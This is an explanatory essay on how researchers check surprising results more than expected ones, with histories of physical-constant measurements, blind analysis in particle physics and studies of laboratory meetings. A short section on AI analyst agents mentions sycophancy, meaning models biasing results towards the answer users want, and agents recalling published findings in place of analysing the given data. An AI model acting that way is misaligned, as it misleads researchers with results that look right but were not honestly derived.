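# How scientists check AI results that confirm or contradict their expectations

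## What it means to check surprising results harder

Scientists check their own work for mistakes more carefully when a result surprises them. They go back to the data and the code, whereas they usually put a result that looks right into the paper. This habit is much older than AI, but it matters more now that AI systems carry out whole data analyses and the people who receive the results have to decide which ones to check.

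Suppose a researcher is testing a blood-pressure drug that has no effect, and runs the same script on patient data from two hospitals. Some clinics record blood pressure in kilopascals, but the script reads those figures as millimetres of mercury, so an ordinary reading of 120 becomes 16. At the first hospital, this error affects a few patients in the drug group, and the drug appears to lower blood pressure by 8 points, about what earlier trials suggested. At the second, it affects a large part of the placebo group, and the drug appears to raise blood pressure by 40 points. The researcher knows the 40-point rise can't be right, so they read the code line by line, find the unit error and correct the second analysis, but they leave the 8-point result in the draft.

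The 8-point fall is an *expected result*, meaning one in the direction or range that the researcher thought most likely before seeing it. *Asymmetric scrutiny* means checking expected and unexpected results for mistakes with different amounts of effort. Both runs of the script were *flawed analyses*, meaning they contained a mistake, and both gave a *wrong result*, meaning one whose conclusion is false. A flaw does not always make the result wrong. In the comments under *Error detection bias in research*, a LessWrong post by neq1, a particle physicist recalls finding a sign error in thesis code and says that correcting it barely changed the answer. An analysis with no mistake can also give a wrong result if the sample is unlucky.

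The *detection rate* is the share of flawed analyses whose flaw somebody finds before publication. Asymmetric scrutiny is harmful because it gives expected and unexpected results different detection rates.

### Expecting a result and wanting it

A *wanted result* is one the researcher hopes for. It is often also the expected result, since people tend to test ideas they believe. *There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) discusses placebo tests, where the two almost always coincide. In a placebo test, an economist applies a method where there should be nothing to find, for example by estimating a policy's effect on the years before it began. The economist expects to find no effect, and also hopes to, because that result suggests the method works. A coding error that hides a real pattern will therefore look like a passed test. Ferman and Finamor warn that such errors could leave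 too many false negatives in published papers and so conceal problems with the main analysis.

A researcher with a bold hypothesis may want a result they don't expect. If they think an idea has a one-in-ten chance of being true, and would become famous if it were, it is hard to predict which results they will check harder. In *Skewed inspection and malleable hypotheses*, a post for the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), Hopin Lee notes that researchers sometimes embrace a finding that challenges the status quo and hardly examine it. In *The principle of assumed error*, the neuroscientist Poldrack (2016) is equally suspicious of results that fit a prediction and results that merely seem "cool". Habits also differ from person to person. A commenter on Poldrack's post reports the opposite tendency, believing disappointing results too readily and having to make a deliberate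 effort to look at them again.

Psychologists have tried to separate the effect of wanting a result from the effect of expecting it. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, questioned Americans before the 2016 presidential election, when many people wanted Donald Trump to win but thought Hillary Clinton would. Participants read about polls favouring one candidate and then revised their forecasts. Among the 811 people analysed, forecasts moved further when the polls favoured the candidate the person wanted, whether or not the person had expected that candidate to win. Forecasts did not move further when the polls matched people's expectations. In the full sample they moved further when the polls contradicted expectations, probably because people who began nearly certain had little room to become more so. Voters revising a forecast are very different from scientists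 debugging a script, but the experiment is a reason for caution when researchers both expected and wanted the same answer, because such a case cannot show which of the two made them stop checking.

### How honest checking produces biased results

A coding mistake can push an estimate up as easily as down. If researchers caught half of all mistakes whatever the result, the rest would scatter published estimates more widely around the truth without shifting their average. But if researchers mostly catch the mistakes that carry an estimate outside the range they expected, the remaining mistakes are disproportionately ones that left the estimate inside that range or moved it there. The average then drifts towards the expectation, even though nobody cheated and every correction was right. Ferman and Finamor make the same distinction between errors that researchers catch at the same rate whatever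 the result, which add only dispersion, and detection that depends on the result, which lets even well-intentioned researchers introduce a systematic bias.

*Error detection bias in research*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with a relative risk, the ratio of the risk of disease in an exposed group to the risk in an unexposed one. A researcher who expects a value of about 1.5 might not be surprised by anything between 0.9 and 2.0. If the true value lies in that range and a coding error shifts the estimate slightly, the wrong estimate doesn't surprise the researcher, who checks it only casually. If the error pushes the estimate out of the range, the researcher searches seriously and has a good chance of finding the error. The worst case is when the true value lies outside the range and the error brings the estimate back inside it, because the researcher then misses a real discovery and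 has no reason to look for it. The post therefore predicts that journal articles will contain errors at a higher rate when their results match what the researchers expected.

The harm depends partly on how accurate researchers' expectations are. If they are usually right about the direction of an effect, an undetected error mostly distorts their estimate of its size, but if they are often wrong, it can make them miss the finding. The harm also depends on how many errors there are to catch. The post offers only a guess, that coding errors affect at least 20% of published studies, but Ferman and Finamor cite a mass replication project that found them in about a quarter of recent studies from leading economics and political science journals.

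One of the commenters makes a decent defence of the habit. Correct answers are a tiny part of all possible answers, so a broken script will rarely land near the expected value by luck. A surprising result is therefore better evidence of a mistake than an unsurprising one, and a researcher with limited time should spend more of it checking surprising results. The defence works well for gross errors like the 40-point rise but, as the same commenter concedes, poorly for errors that shift an answer modestly. When a script contains several of these smaller errors, a researcher who fixes only the ones pushing the result away from the expected value will move it towards that value, even if each fix is correct.

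Some mistakes tend to push results in one direction. Poldrack gives the example of a program that learns to predict an outcome and is then tested, because of a coding error, on data it has already seen. It scored about 80%, while the correct procedure gave about 68%. An error like this makes the method look better than it is, and people seldom recheck their code when the results look good.

Researchers have often described checking unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, and many of their accounts draw on their own mistakes. The textbook chapter *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* quotes a researcher named Friedlander, who admitted in 1964 to computing a set of reliability scores, finding them distressingly low, and repeating the arithmetic more carefully. The new scores were all above 0.70, and Friedlander doubted that a pleasing first set would have been recalculated.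 *Biased Debugging* (2013), a neuroscience blog post, argues that coding errors add non-random noise to research because an error that yields a plausible result is far less likely to be found than one that yields a crazy result. In *Fooling Ourselves*, a 2015 *Nature* article, the science journalist Nuzzo called the problem "asymmetric attention" and noted that some people call it disconfirmation bias.

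Nuzzo opens with the statistician Andrew Gelman, who had co-authored a paper reporting that Democratic candidates could gain votes by moving slightly to the right on economic policy. Five years later, an undergraduate trying to replicate the work found that one variable had the wrong sign. Gelman published a correction telling readers to treat the paper's crucial section as wrong until proved otherwise. He said the error had gone unnoticed for so long because the results had "seemed perfectly reasonable". Poldrack, Hagen and Bissett (2020), in *Coding error postmortem*, report a similar episode in their own laboratory. A bug in a data-conversion script had inflated a behavioural measure in the direction they expected. A colleague had reviewed the main analysis script but not that one. An outside team, whose study the laboratory's paper had criticised, found the bug. Poldrack and his colleagues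 suggest the term "bug-hacking" for the tendency to find bugs mainly when they contradict the hypothesis.

Stories like these show that people miss errors when a result looks right, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens, because an error that lasted for years is more likely to be retold than one caught in five minutes. Measuring the rate requires a comparison in which the same mistake produces a welcome result for some people and an unwelcome one for others, as in Ferman and Finamor's randomised coding test of job applicants.

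### Neighbouring problems

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek, notice and trust evidence that fits what one already believes. It affects which studies people cite and which questions they ask, and asymmetric scrutiny is the part of it that concerns checking for mistakes. *Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output without checking it as carefully as the same work from another source. By itself, it lets more errors through whether the results confirm or contradict expectations. The two can combine, which is worse than either alone, because a person who trusts the machine by default may look at its code only when the answer is strange.

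Publication bias arises later, when authors and journals publish some kinds of results more readily than others, especially statistically significant ones. It can occur even when the analyses contain no mistakes. P-hacking is the practice most similar to asymmetric scrutiny. It means trying different *specifications* (complete sets of choices about variables, exclusions, controls and statistical model) until one gives a significant result. Each specification may be defensible on its own, and the bias comes from choosing among them. Asymmetric scrutiny, by contrast, involves an actual mistake that a second look might have found. In practice the two are not sharply separated, because a researcher who dislikes a result and goes back to "check" it may fix a bug, change an exclusion rule, or do both. Poldrack says the procedure resembles p-hacking. *Biased Debugging* considers the debugging version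 more insidious because its bias towards false positives is harder to notice.

### When an AI does the analysis

An *AI analyst* is a language-model agent that writes and runs the code for a data analysis or calculation and reports the result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), the agent receives a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate. It then cleans the data, picks the variables and the statistical model, and writes a report, all without human oversight. The study ran 4,946 such analyses. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that one analysis takes about 15 minutes and costs about $1.68. A person who used to wait weeks for one result can now have dozens by the evening, each with its own code, and will not read all of it. They have to choose which code to check, and the easiest rule is to check the code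 behind the results that look odd.

Researchers were already checking AI-written code largely by its results before agents became common. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts, collected in 2025, in which researchers described one task they had given to an AI tool and how they judged the outcome. Running the code was mentioned in 52.8% of accounts, inspecting its output in 22.5% and reading the code in 19.4%. Fewer accounts mentioned comparison with a known result (7.5%), automated tests (about 3%) or review by another person (2%). One respondent began reading the software's documentation because a chart came out "slightly different than what I expected". Another checked whether results "look reasonable and match what I expect".

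These are recollections, and people may well have done more checking than they wrote down. Comparing a result with what one knows of the data is also a real test, and sometimes the only one available, but it cannot catch an error that produces the expected answer. Reading the code has some of the same weakness, because readers have expectations about code too. One scientist interviewed for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) said the sign of usable code was that it "looks familiar". In the survey, respondents' confidence in their own checking had no reliable link to the checks they reported, and it rose with their confidence in the tool.

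Most of those respondents were using chatbots and reading or running the output. Agents can test their own code, which may raise the detection rate for all errors, but O'Brien and colleagues note that agents also produce far more code outside the scientist's direct oversight. The scientist may see a finished report first, and see the code only if something prompts them to ask for it.

Whether wrong results that match expectations are the most likely to be published depends on how unequally results are checked, which direction AI errors tend to go, and which results journals publish. Someone would need to measure the difference in checking. A unit mix-up can shift a result in either direction, but in some of the pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, the AI recalled published findings from its training data instead of analysing the dataset, and that kind of mistake always gives the known answer.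 *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to give the answer its user seems to want, would bias results towards that answer. Journals may prefer striking results to dull ones, which would make surprising errors more likely to be published. Even a count of published errors could mislead, because if most published results are expected ones, most published errors could be too, even if everyone had checked all results equally.

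## Physical measurements that followed earlier values, and blind analysis as a response

Physicists have measured some quantities many times and now know their values far more precisely than early experimenters did, so historians can check whether each published result was suspiciously close to the one before. If experimenters scrutinize unexpected results more than expected ones, new values should be close to old ones even when the old ones are wrong.

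### The electron's charge after Millikan

The most famous example is the charge of the electron. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a value obtained by timing tiny charged oil drops as they fell through air and then rose in an electric field. If the viscosity of air is known, the speed of the fall gives a drop's size and weight, and the speed of the rise then gives its charge. Millikan's value was about 0.6% too low.

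In a 1974 graduation speech at Caltech, Richard Feynman said that Millikan had used a wrong value for the viscosity of air, and that later measurements of the electron's charge each came out a little higher than the last until they settled at the right number. His explanation was that physicists who got a value far above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, and usually found one. When they got a value close to Millikan's, they "didn't look so hard".

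Feynman gave no source. SciPython's blog post *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects the published values that could be found, and the main experimental ones are below. The modern value is 1.6022 × 10⁻¹⁹ C.

| Year | Experimenter | Method | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 |
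| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.6028 ± 0.0008 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 |
| 1937 | von Friesen | Electron diffraction | 1.5998 ± 0.0017 |

The values climb from 1913 to 1931, as Feynman said, but the climb consists of three X-ray measurements made within about three years, and it slightly overshoots the modern value before coming back down. Wadlund's result is the best evidence for Feynman's account. The X-ray method uses the spacing of atoms in a crystal and doesn't depend on the viscosity of air, yet Wadlund's value almost exactly matched Millikan's, more than four stated uncertainties below the modern one. Bäcklin's 1929 value was also low, but its uncertainty covers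 the modern value. Of the two oil-drop results from 1936, one is well above Millikan's and the other well below, which is odd if experimenters were steering towards his value.

The viscosity error also offers a more ordinary explanation for any low oil-drop values. Everyone who used the same incorrect value for the viscosity of air would have got too low a charge, however carefully they checked the rest of their work.

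Millikan's stated uncertainty may have mattered too. His 1913 paper claimed to include every drop studied over 60 consecutive days, but his notebooks show otherwise, according to Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*. He left out many drops for good reasons, such as faulty equipment, and a few only because their charges were too far from the value he believed. Excluding outlying data makes a measurement look more precise than it is. A statistics paper, *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024), suggests that a wider, more realistic interval might have helped later researchers reach the correct value sooner. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, since a physicist who gets a higher number has more reason to doubt it when the accepted value looks very precise.

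Feynman may still have been right about what happened in some laboratories, because a table of published values can't show who went back to look for mistakes. But this table gives only modest support for the gradual rise in values he described.

### Constants that stayed put and then jumped

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, studied more systematically how often a new value for a constant fell far outside the uncertainty stated for the old one. They examined measurements of the speed of light going back to 1875 and successive recommended values for constants including Planck's constant, the electron's charge and mass, and Avogadro's number.

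*The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) uses a "surprise index", the share of new results that differ from the old result by more than 2.3 times the old result's stated standard deviation. The index would be about 2% if new results scattered around old ones as the stated uncertainties implied, but the paper reports values between about 10% and 40%.

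By itself this shows only that physicists were overconfident. An experimenter who overlooks a source of error will state too small an uncertainty whether or not they care about the answer, and Jeng notes that underestimated error bars need not mean bias. Clustering is the evidence that people stopped looking for errors too early. On Henrion and Fischhoff's graph, measurements of the speed of light twice gather around one value for years and then jump to another, often many error bars away.

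They also found a constant whose measurements agreed too well. It was the ratio between the ohm as derived from basic physical definitions and the ohm kept by the US National Bureau of Standards in its reference resistors. The ratio should be exactly one if all the calibrations were right, so everybody knew the answer in advance. Given their stated uncertainties, the published ratios had only a 1 in 200 chance of being so close to one. The experimenters may have stopped correcting their work when they reached one. They may also have overstated their uncertainties, which would make even unbiased results seem too close to one, although that would be unusual because physicists often understated them.

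The speed of light best shows how a cluster forms, because *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) gives the individual values. In 1935 Michelson, Pease and Pearson published a value of 299,774 kilometres per second, based on almost 3,000 observations with a rotating mirror. Over the next six years Anderson and Hüttel, who used an electrically controlled light shutter, obtained 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776. The physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values for the constants, settled on 299,776 with an uncertainty of 4. The correct figure is about 299,792, which is higher than Birge's value by four times his stated uncertainty.

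Birge looked back on the episode in 1957. Eight results from six investigators, using four completely different methods, had agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated uncertainties implied, and all were wrong in the same direction. Birge thought this was because a precise experiment usually starts out with many instrumental problems that push its result far from the accepted value. In his account, the investigator looks for these problems until the result comes close to that value, and then stops looking.

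#### Shared corrections and shared equipment

Isaac mentions in a footnote that some of the agreement has another cause. Anderson's first value and Hüttel's were originally 299,764 and 299,768. Both rose to 299,771 after publication, when Anderson adopted a correction that Birge had suggested for the speed at which a varying light signal travels through air. The correction was physically justified and applied to both experiments for the same reason, but it moved both values towards the cluster.

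The correction has a large effect on the statistics. If the stated uncertainties were right, there would be only about a 1% chance of the four values from 1935 to 1941 agreeing as closely as the corrected figures do. For the figures as first published, the chance is about 11%, which is hardly suspicious. Four measurements are too few to settle anything, and Birge was judging a larger set. Still, much of the agreement among these four appeared only after the experimenters had finished. Birge had favoured 299,776 since 1934, so the low values may have prompted the search for a correction, though the correction would have been right either way.

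Anderson and Hüttel also used the same kind of light shutter, so a fault in the technique could have pushed all three of their results the same way. But it could not have affected results from the rotating mirror, and Birge was surprised that methods with such different weaknesses should all be wrong by a similar amount. Shared corrections and equipment explain part of the cluster, and Birge's account of stopping early plausibly explains some of the rest.

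Birge also made the cluster look more certain than it was. Birge himself calculated the uncertainty of 6 on the 1935 measurement, after splitting the observations into a sharply peaked "good" group and a widely scattered "bad" one. If the uncertainty is based on the spread of all the observations instead, the correct speed is less than one and a half standard deviations from the measured value, and the result no longer looks like a serious error.

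Wartime radar finally showed that the clustered values were wrong. British engineers guiding bombers by radio found that the official speed of light gave them the wrong distances. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting a similar American system for surveying, found that its distances didn't match those surveyed on the ground. He checked the devices and the calculations for a fault, and only as a last resort worked out the speed of light that would make the distances agree, which was 299,792.4 km/s. At the Army Map Service, Mary Jane Camplair had independently analysed the same mismatch and reached almost the same figure. Aslakson first doubted the surprising result, as most scientists would, but he had ground distances to test it against.

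#### Cases closer to the laboratory

Published values show where each experimenter stopped, but give little indication of why. Some of the episodes Jeng collects show more of what the experimenters did. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. Their model predicted 1, and they obtained 1.02 with an uncertainty of 0.10. The correct value is about 2. Around the same time, the American physicist Barnett obtained 2.0 and 2.3 in two sets of experiments. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, Barnett repeated the work and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

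The historian Peter Galison speculates that Einstein and de Haas fixed the instrumental errors that raised their value and left alone those that lowered it, which would be the asymmetric scrutiny Birge described. Barnett's change of result is harder to explain without some influence from the earlier value.

Calculations can go wrong in the same way. Nichols and Hull, who made the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light, reported agreement with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Bell and Green later found that the original calculation used a wrong physical constant, confused two kinds of logarithm and contained several unit errors. With these errors corrected, the measurement differed from the theory by 10%. Jeng thinks it reasonable to suppose that Nichols and Hull would have checked their arithmetic again if the errors had moved their result away from the theory.

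Evidence also suggests that people lean towards the expected answer before anyone begins checking. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal reviewed 21 psychology studies in which both machines and human observers had recorded the responses. About two-thirds of the observers' recording errors favoured their own hypothesis, whereas unbiased errors would have split evenly. In a case like this, checking all results equally carefully would still leave more errors for the hypothesis than against it.

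### Faster-than-light neutrinos and primordial gravitational waves

Two modern announcements seem at first to test the idea, because one was very unwelcome and the other very welcome. OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos, which are nearly massless particles, sent from the CERN laboratory 730 kilometres away. In September 2011 its team reported that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. If true, this would have contradicted a basic principle of relativity, and hardly anyone believed it.

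The team had already spent months looking for a fault, and it published partly so that others could look too. It repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos to remove one suspected source of error, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. In February 2012, five months after the announcement, the team reported two faults in its equipment. A loose fibre-optic connection had delayed the time signal to the detector's main clock by about 73 billionths of a second, and the clock had been running slightly fast, which partly offset the delay. Cosmic-ray records from a neighbouring detector confirmed the timing shift, and neutrinos arrived at the expected time at another detector, ICARUS.

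BICEP2 was a telescope at the South Pole that studied the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. In March 2014 its team announced that it had found a swirling pattern in the light's polarisation, apparently left by gravitational waves from the first moments after the Big Bang. Cosmologists had hoped for such a signal for decades, because it would be strong evidence for inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast.

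The BICEP2 team had spent about three years checking the instrument, and it split the data in more than a dozen ways to look for false signals. The pattern it measured was real, but the team was wrong about where the pattern came from. Dust in our galaxy also polarises light, and BICEP2 observed at only one frequency, so it could not separate dust from gravitational waves without outside information. The team relied on models of the dust, one of which used a map taken from a slide in a talk by the rival Planck satellite team.

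Two groups of outside cosmologists argued in May 2014 that dust might explain the whole signal. In September the Planck team published measurements showing that there was enough dust to do so, and in January 2015 the BICEP2 and Planck teams jointly reported no significant evidence of gravitational waves. The correction took about ten months from the announcement, twice as long as OPERA's.

The two cases fit the idea in one respect. The OPERA team treated its own result as a probable mistake and asked for help finding it, while the BICEP2 team presented its result as a discovery, and outsiders did most of the doubting. But the difference in how long the two errors took to find is weak evidence, because finding a loose connector required access to the equipment, and settling the dust question required measurements that the Planck team had not yet published. The BICEP2 result was also only partly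 expected. Many cosmologists wanted it but had not expected so strong a signal, because it was nearly twice an upper limit that Planck had already published.

Both mistakes were found because the announcements were so important that physicists all over the world examined them. Few results, welcome or not, get that much scrutiny. Asymmetric scrutiny does the most harm to an ordinary measurement that agrees with the previous one, because nobody has any reason to recheck it.

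### How blind analysis works

*Blind analysis* means finishing and checking an analysis while its result is hidden or disguised. Medicine has a related practice, the double-blind trial, in which neither patients nor doctors know who received the treatment. In physics, the analysts must not know the result, so that they can't use it to decide when to stop looking for mistakes.

In *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Roodman describes an early example from 1933. Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and the value he calculated depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked the machinist to choose an angle of around 340 degrees without telling him the exact value. He measured the angle accurately only when the analysis was complete and the result ready to publish, so the final answer could not influence his work before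 then.

#### Hiding a number

Modern experiments usually use software to hide the answer from the analysts. Suppose a team is measuring the lifetime of a particle. Earlier experiments agreed on 1.50 picoseconds, but the true value is 1.60. The team's first analysis contains a timing error that adds 0.08 and a background error that subtracts 0.10, so it gives 1.58. Without blinding, the team sees that this is higher than expected, searches for a reason, and finds the timing error. Fixing it lowers the result to the expected 1.50. Satisfied, the team publishes this wrong result with the background error still in it.

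Suppose a program secretly adds a random number, say −0.37, to every result it displays. The team first sees 1.21. It fixes the timing error, and the displayed value falls to 1.13. Nobody can tell whether this agrees with the earlier experiments, so the team has no reason to stop. It works through the rest of its planned checks, then finds and corrects the background error, which raises the displayed value to 1.23. Once the team agrees that the analysis is finished, the program reveals the offset, and subtracting −0.37 from 1.23 gives 1.60.

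Blinding changed the team's reason for stopping, but the hidden offset did not reveal the background error. If none of the planned checks had covered that error, the blind team would also have published 1.50.

An offset alone still shows which way each correction moves the result. KTeV, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, dealt with this when it measured a tiny difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter in particles called kaons. As Roodman explains, its program also multiplied the answer by a secret choice of +1 or −1:

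displayed value = (+1 or −1) × real value + hidden offset

If the secret sign was −1, a correction that lowered the real value would raise the displayed one. The analysts could therefore see the size of each change but not its direction. KTeV revealed the real value only a week before announcing its result.

#### Hiding the signal region

When physicists search for a rare event, the result is often a count, and adding a constant to hide it makes little sense, so they hide part of the data instead. One experiment looked for a forbidden decay of the kaon into a muon and an electron. If the decay happened, its events would fall within a small range of mass and momentum, so the team hid all the data in a box around that range. Before looking inside the box, the team used the data outside it to choose the rules for accepting events and to estimate how many background events to expect.

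A few events can decide the result of a search, and in an open search the analyst can see them while setting the selection rules. The analyst might tighten a rule slightly and remove some events that look like background, which would make the limit on the decay stronger than it should be. An analyst hoping for a discovery might adjust the rule to keep them. Either change could seem sensible on its own. Teams usually make the hidden box larger than the region they care about, so that they can also set the region's final boundaries without seeing the events inside.

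#### Scrambling the labels

A graph can reveal a result even when the number is hidden. BABAR, an experiment at Stanford, compared the decay times of particles called B mesons with those of their antimatter partners, and anyone who saw the two curves could tell roughly how much they differed. The team therefore reversed one of the curves and shifted both by a hidden amount. This let the team check the data for strange features without seeing the difference it was trying to measure.

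Fields outside physics can use simpler versions of blind analysis. In *Blind analysis* (*Nature*, 2015), MacCoun and Perlmutter recommend having someone, or preferably a program, alter data values or labels before the rest of the team begins work. In a drug trial, for example, a program might randomly swap the treatment and placebo labels so that analysts could clean the data and choose exclusions without learning whether the drug seemed to work.

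#### What may change after the result appears

Blinding only works if the team doesn't adjust the analysis after seeing the result. Junk and Lyons (2020), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, give the strict rule that the team must agree beforehand to accept whatever result it gets, and that if it then changes any step, the procedure was not fully blind. Before seeing the result, the team can change anything. BABAR's internal reviewers examined each analysis while the result was still hidden, and the analysts made the changes they asked for before revealing it.

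A team may still find a mistake after unblinding, and it should not publish a number it knows is wrong. MacCoun and Perlmutter allow further analysis at that stage, provided the researchers label it as done after unblinding. Readers can then see what the team decided before it knew the result and what it changed later.

The same problem arises when a team develops its methods on some of its real data. Roodman describes fixing the analysis on a small sample and then applying it to the full data set. Junk and Lyons are stricter, and say the team must leave that sample out of the final result to call the analysis fully blind. This leaves less data for the result, so it helps to decide the sample's size in advance.

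### What blind analysis has achieved, and where it fails

A striking example came from a search for free quarks, particles with one-third or two-thirds of the electron's charge. William Fairbank's group measured the charges on small niobium spheres and found −0.343, 0.001 and 0.328 electron charges, close to the multiples of one-third that the theory predicted. Other groups found no free quarks, and critics suspected that Fairbank's complicated calculations were biased towards the expected values. According to Jeng, the group then repeated its analysis with a hidden random offset and found charges of 0.189 and 0.253, which fitted neither the quark theory nor any other major theory.

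Before-and-after comparisons like this are rare, because a team usually analyses its data either blind or in the open. Most of the evidence for blind analysis is therefore indirect. Roodman points to 14 measurements of the relative lifetimes of B mesons that agreed more closely than expected. Given their uncertainties, agreement that close would occur by chance only 1.5% of the time. Roodman finds this suspicious but doesn't think it counts against any particular measurement. In their review *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman (2005) also describe the evidence of bias in past measurements as circumstantial. The argument for blinding is still strong, because nobody can estimate the size of this bias and add it to the stated uncertainty, as they would with an ordinary instrumental error.

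KTeV's result shows that a blind analysis can produce a value far from an earlier one. An earlier Fermilab experiment had found a value of about 7 parts in 10,000, close enough to zero that the effect might not have existed. KTeV announced 28 in 1999, much closer to the figure from a rival experiment at CERN. With more data and an improved analysis, it lowered this to about 21 in 2003. Hiding the answer kept the earlier value from biasing the new one downward, but it did not make the 1999 figure accurate.

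The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which measures the magnetism of a heavier relative of the electron, used a particularly elaborate form of blinding. As Isaac describes, an outsider changed the rate of the experiment's clock by a small secret amount, and six analysis groups each added their own software blinding. The groups removed the software blinding to compare results, but learned the true clock rate only after deciding to publish. The 2021 result differed from the theoretical prediction by 4.2 standard deviations. The gap closed when theorists revised their prediction in 2025, correcting a problem that blinding the measurement could not have prevented.

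Some measurements are difficult to blind. To measure how often a particle decays in a particular way, analysts usually have to study the decays themselves, which tells them roughly how many there are. In a search for an unknown particle, it isn't obvious which data to hide, because nobody knows where the particle will appear. Roodman thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias, and physicists have repeatedly found convincing bumps in their data that turned out not to be particles.

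Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, argues that physicists apply blinding inconsistently when they look for new particles and forces, and that published papers often fail to explain how strict the blinding was. A reader who sees the word "blind" may not know whether the team hid the whole signal region until the end or looked at part of it while choosing its methods.

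Blinding can also remove a useful warning, because a hidden offset can conceal a wildly implausible answer. This drawback matters more when the code is unreliable. With a large enough offset, the 40-point rise in the blood-pressure example would have looked no stranger than the 8-point fall. Physicists partly compensate by testing the analysis on control data whose correct answer they know. The same precaution would matter in a blind check of AI-written code, where a gross error might otherwise go unnoticed until the offset was removed.

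OPERA analysed its neutrino data blind, deliberately using out-of-date timing calibrations from 2006 that made the neutrinos appear to arrive 1,048.5 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. The team applied the up-to-date corrections only at the end, which removed 987.8 billionths and left 60.7. This kept the analysts from adjusting the result towards the speed of light, but a loose connection had already shifted the times in the data. The team found the fault only because the result was so hard to believe that they kept looking.

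## Laboratory meetings and a randomised coding test

Published measurements seldom show what scientists did when a result surprised them, so the psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on the weekly meetings of leading biology laboratories in the United States. He recorded the meetings, interviewed the scientists and read their grant proposals and draft papers. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed 12 of these meetings, four from each of three molecular biology laboratories at one university. The laboratories studied how genes control replication in bacteria, parasites and viruses.

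At these meetings the scientists discussed 417 results from 165 experiments. Just over half, 223, contradicted their predictions. The scientists usually went on to the next experiment they had planned when a result came out as predicted, but looked for an explanation when it didn't. They blamed the method for 196 of the 223 unexpected results (88%), suspecting, for example, that they had incubated the samples at the wrong temperature. They looked first to their theories for an explanation of only 27.

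The scientists followed up 154 of the unexpected results by repeating the experiment, changing the method or including similar conditions in other experiments. The unexpected result came back in 84 cases, and they now offered a theoretical explanation for 51 of these and still blamed the method for the other 33. The share of results that they explained by theory had risen from 12% to 61%.

This seems a sensible way to run a laboratory. The scientists knew from experience that experiments often go wrong, and about 70 of the unexpected results they followed up did not recur. Some of those may have been real effects that disappeared because the follow-up used a different method, but many were probably mistakes.

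Nobody knows how many of the 194 expected results would have failed the same test, because the scientists had little reason to repeat them. Later experiments gave the scientists some protection against false results, since an experiment that builds on one may fail and lead them to recheck it. A data analysis that goes straight into a paper lacks this protection.

Fugelsang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the pattern with 32 students. Each student read about a red pill and then saw the records of 40 patients, one at a time, who had taken either the red pill or a blue one. After every ten patients, the student rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the red pill made people happy. Some students' descriptions gave the pill a plausible way of working, such as raising serotonin in the brain, and others an implausible one, such as killing a bacterium that had no link to mood. In fact every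 student saw both kinds, along with a pill whose ingredients were unknown. The strength of the evidence also varied:

strength = share happy after the red pill − share happy after the blue pill

This was 0.7 for strong evidence and 0.3 for weak evidence. Students rated the pill higher when the evidence was strong, by 2.0 points if the pill was plausible and by 1.3 points if it was implausible. As the number of patients grew, the students gave more weight to strong evidence for an implausible pill, and after 40 patients the pill's plausibility no longer had a statistically significant effect on the gap between ratings for strong and weak evidence.

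However, the students resisted some surprises more than others. They needed records from many patients to accept that an implausible pill worked, but from only a few to accept that a plausible pill didn't. They also couldn't check the records for mistakes, so the experiment measured how quickly they changed their beliefs, which is only part of what the biologists were doing.

### Paying attention to anomalies

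Dunbar's recordings also gave a rather different picture of how scientists treat surprises. In *How Scientists Reason*, a master's thesis at McGill University, Baker (1994) analysed four meetings that Dunbar had recorded at a prominent immunology laboratory. Two researchers presented 70 experimental conditions between them. The result was expected in 22 and unexpected in 27, and in the other 21 the presenter had made no clear prediction.

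The laboratory's members talked far more about the unexpected results. Baker counted 164 separate passages in which presenters reasoned about unexpected results and 43 in which they reasoned about expected ones. Their colleagues interrupted with questions or comments 176 times about unexpected results and 23 times about expected ones, or about six or seven times per unexpected result and once per expected result.

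Unlike the molecular biologists, the immunologists spent little of this time on what might have gone wrong. They tried to explain the result away in only 18 of the 255 passages about unexpected results, for instance by arguing that somebody had done the experiment incorrectly, and they used the result to build a theory in 161.

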